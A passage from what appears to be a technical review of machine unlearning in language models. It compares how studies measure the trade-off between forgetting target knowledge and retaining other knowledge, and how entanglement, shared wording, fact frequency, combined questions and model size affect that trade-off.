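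Calibration doesn't settle every ranking, though. Across both models and all three splits, NPO beats plain gradient ascent in three of six comparisons with the original wording and in five of six with paraphrases. Retention also still varied, from 86% to 94% of its original value on the 5% split with Llama-2-7B, so some of the smaller gaps in forgetting may reflect differences in retention. Gentler training with the same method also wouldn't have produced the blended model, so the test ranks each method together with the blending.

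### The area under a curve

Comparing methods at equal retention shows their ranking at only one retention level, and the ranking may differ at another level if their curves cross. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, point out that when each method is represented by one saved model, the rule for choosing that model can decide which method looks best. They rank methods in eight settings by the area under the whole curve, and their own method, PINT, comes first on average. PINT makes the model's internal state before each forget token carry less information about that token, while a retain loss keeps the internal states on retain text close to their original values.

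Two methods can have the same area under their trade-off curves but differ in retention at the level of forgetting a developer needs. Suppose both start with target and retention scores of 1. At a target score of 0.5, the first method has a retention score of 0.9 and the second 0.8. At a target score of 0, the retention scores are 0.4 and 0.6. With straight lines between these points, the area under each curve is 0.80. The first method is better for a developer who needs partial forgetting, and the second for one who needs complete removal.

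A curve that extends to a target score of zero also rewards over-forgetting, because even a retrained model usually scores above zero. Shkabrii and colleagues mark how far forgetting should go in each of their settings. Where they could retrain a model, they use its score, and for multiple-choice tests like WMDP they use the score expected from guessing.

### Models with better-separated knowledge

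Better settings can bring a method closer to its limit, but one explanation for the limit itself is entanglement. If a model uses the same internal structure for biology and for everything else, removing biology should damage the rest. According to *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026), Mavrothalassitis and colleagues likewise trace failures of gradient ascent to statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets. Most studies of entanglement change the data or the unlearning method, so they can't isolate the model's own effect.

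Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and changed the model. They trained six models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia. In every layer, they reserved a small group of parameters for biology, consisting of one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. A training procedure called selective gradient masking then treated articles in three ways:

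- Biology articles updated only the reserved parameters.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, the procedure switched the reserved parameters off, so the model had to predict that text without them.
- The remaining articles updated all parameters as usual.

The six models used this procedure for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. As that share rose, the models' internal states on biology and on other text became better separated by all three measures used. The biggest increase came between 40% and 60%. The researchers left the reserved parameters in place after training, so each model still had its biology knowledge when unlearning began.

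They then applied three unlearning methods to every model. The first was a version of gradient difference that gives slightly less weight to forget tokens that are already improbable. The second was RMU. The third trains only on retain data while pushing the parameters away from their original values. For each curve, they tried four to six settings with five random seeds. They stopped a run once its biology loss rose slightly above that of a model trained without biology articles, because any further increase would reflect general damage.

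The models are compared at the point where each one's loss on biology has risen by 0.4, which lowers the typical probability of a correct token by about a third. With gradient difference and with RMU, the ordinary model's retain loss had risen about four times as much as that of the best-separated models. With the third method, it had risen only 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped.

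This is the most direct evidence so far that the model itself limits the trade-off, but the results are uneven. With RMU, the model that used masking for only 20% of its training did about as well as the best-separated ones, which doesn't fit the idea that more separation steadily improves the trade-off. RMU also did so little damage to retention that a fourfold difference is small in absolute terms. The researchers tested medicine, chemistry and earth science separately, because these subjects are close to biology and the retain set left them out. On these subjects, gradient difference again did about four times as much damage in the ordinary model, but there was no clear order among the models with RMU.

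The experiment can't show that entanglement alone caused the difference. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may have changed other properties of the models. For example, the masking concentrates biology knowledge in a few parameters, which could make it easier to remove even if its representations still overlapped with others. The study also measures only loss on Wikipedia text, so it is unknown whether the models could answer questions about what they had kept.

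### Facts from the same passage

The wording of the training text can also tie facts together. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned models on 862 facts about 100 invented people. One version of the data stated each fact separately, and another put all the facts about a person in one paragraph. They then tried to remove 100 of the facts and drew a curve for each model by varying either the number of gradient-ascent steps or the strength of the task-vector method, which trains a copy of the model to overfit the forget set, then moves the original model's parameters in the opposite direction.

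The scores on the target facts and on the other facts are each divided by their starting values before the area under the curve is computed. An area of 0.5 means that the model forgets the target facts and the other facts at the same rate. Each cell in the table lists the area for gradient ascent first and for task vectors second.

| Training text and target | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
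| Separate facts, some removed | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.65 / 0.67 |
| Mixed paragraphs, some facts removed | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.45 / 0.52 |
| Mixed paragraphs, all facts about ten people removed | 0.55 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.56 |
| Paragraphs with one fact per sentence, some facts removed | 0.60 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.61 |

When forget and retain facts shared a paragraph, unlearning was hardly selective. Giving each fact its own sentence restored much of the selectivity, so the problem seems to come more from the shared wording than from the shared paragraph. Neither method uses a retain loss, but Wu and colleagues report the same pattern with gradient difference, which does.

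TOFU's results come from training examples that each state one or a few facts about a single author, so a developer can remove Carmen Montenegro without touching any text that mentions the other 199 authors. Selective removal would probably be harder if one article had described Montenegro together with several other novelists.

### How often a fact appeared in training

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested whether facts that appear more often in training data are harder to remove. They trained four small models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies, some repeated ten times as often as the rest. They then trained the models to forget the answers to questions about either the people in the more frequent biographies or the people in the less frequent ones.

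In the 20-million-parameter model, gradient ascent pushed question-answering scores below 20% for both the frequent and the rare people. But when the researchers gave the model the beginning of a biography and let it continue, it kept about 20 points more of its accuracy for the frequent people than for the rare ones. A curve based only on questions would have shown almost no difference.

A repeat of the test on OLMo-7B, an open model whose pretraining text is public, used facts about capital cities, books and other topics. The frequent facts had appeared in that text at least 100 times as often as the rare ones. For the same loss of utility, the model forgot less of the frequent facts than of the rare ones. Where it stopped giving the right answer, it could still identify that answer as true almost as well as before.

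The choice of retention score mattered just as much. As unlearning went on, OLMo became worse at answering questions in its own words, but its scores on short versions of MMLU and another multiple-choice test did not fall. A curve that measures retention with MMLU could therefore show almost no loss even if the model had lost much of its ability to write answers.

The experiments of Wu and colleagues suggest the same. Areas fell, or in one set of runs barely changed, when only the forget facts appeared in three phrasings during training, and mostly rose when only the retain facts did. Using three phrasings also tripled the exposure to those facts, so these results don't separate the effect of variety from that of frequency.

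Knowledge from pretraining also seems harder to remove than knowledge added by fine-tuning. Chew and colleagues used NPO with identical settings on real landmarks that a model already knew and on invented ones that they had taught it. The score on the invented landmarks dropped sharply within the first pass, while the score on the real ones declined much more slowly. They point out that a developer can remove fine-tuned knowledge without losing pretrained knowledge by restoring the parameters from before fine-tuning. In TOFU, however, that would also erase the authors that the model is supposed to remember. For pretrained knowledge, they prove that some loss of retention is unavoidable, though only under assumptions about how the two kinds of knowledge are related. Curves from TOFU and MUSE may therefore make pretrained knowledge look easier to remove than it is.

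### Questions that mix forget and retain content

Almost every curve in this literature measures forgetting and retention on separate sets of questions. A model can do well by recognising which set a question belongs to and refusing or garbling its answers to the forget set. But some real questions involve both the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be kept. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user asking whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. The treatment is harmless medical knowledge, but botulinum toxin is also a potential bioweapon.

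Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) had already shown the problem in *Position* by joining pairs of TOFU questions. One pair asks for the names of two authors, Nikolai Abilov, who is in the forget set, and Adwoa Ampomah, who is not. A retrained model gave a wrong answer about Abilov and named Ampomah correctly. A model trained to prefer refusals declined to answer either question. ECO, which uses a classifier to decide which questions to disrupt, let the whole prompt through, and the model named both authors.

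Across all the pairs, the refusal-trained model and ECO both did much worse on retain questions when they were asked together with a forget question. Gradient ascent had the lowest retention when questions were asked separately, and its retention hardly changed when they were paired.

Hu and colleagues extended the test to three more datasets in the BLUR benchmark, which is unrelated to the two-level method of the same name. They scored each answer by how much of the original model's answer to the retain question it contained. Each cell below gives the score for the retain question alone, then for the combined question.

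| Data | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent with KL | NPO | NPO with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.31 / 0.14 | 0.30 / 0.15 | 0.30 / 0.15 | 0.30 / 0.14 |
| WMDP | 0.23 / 0.06 | 0.29 / 0.08 | 0.19 / 0.06 | 0.20 / 0.03 |
| RWKU | 0.25 / 0.09 | 0.26 / 0.09 | 0.19 / 0.05 | 0.21 / 0.06 |

Every score falls by half or more, and the KL retain term gives no consistent protection. This makes sense if the retain data contain no mixed questions, because the term then keeps the model's outputs close to the original only on ordinary questions.

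The size of the drop is hard to interpret, however, because Hu and colleagues don't report the original model's score on combined questions. In the one example they print, the original model explains Euler's theorem differently when another question comes first. Its score would also have fallen, so unlearning accounts for only part of the drop.

Multiple-choice questions allow a cleaner test. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in WMDP's forget data. The correct answer stayed the same, and the original model generally did slightly better than before. A model unlearned with RMU lost about 28 points of accuracy, falling to near chance. When Hu and colleagues drew the replacements from a longer list of terms, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7% with RMU but changed by less than a point with gradient ascent and NPO. RMU's failure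 resembles its reaction to the word "Challenger" in the SUITE tests. RMU can therefore have an excellent curve on standard questions and still fail on harmless ones that contain certain terms.

If a fact appears in both the forget documents and the retain documents, a model retrained without the forget documents would still learn it, so a good unlearning method should keep it. On a standard trade-off curve, however, forgetting that fact could count as progress. *DUSK*, by Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, introduces a benchmark of documents that mix shared and unique facts, to check that a method removes only what is unique to the forget set.

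### Small models and frontier models

All these comparisons used models that are small by current standards. The models with separated biology knowledge had 254 million parameters, and those trained on repeated biographies had at most 210 million. The studies of shared passages, real-world frequency, calibration and combined questions used models with up to 8 billion. Shkabrii and colleagues also ran PINT on 70-billion-parameter models to show that it scales, but they compared methods only on models with up to 7 billion.

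No AI laboratory appears to have reported fine-tuning a frontier model for unlearning in 2026, though one could have done this work without publishing it. The summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring, but not unlearning.

The limited evidence on model size is discouraging. In experiments by Krishnan and colleagues, larger models stopped answering questions about the target people but kept more of their ability to complete those people's biographies. If that trend continues in much larger models, a curve based on question answering will increasingly overstate how much they have forgotten.
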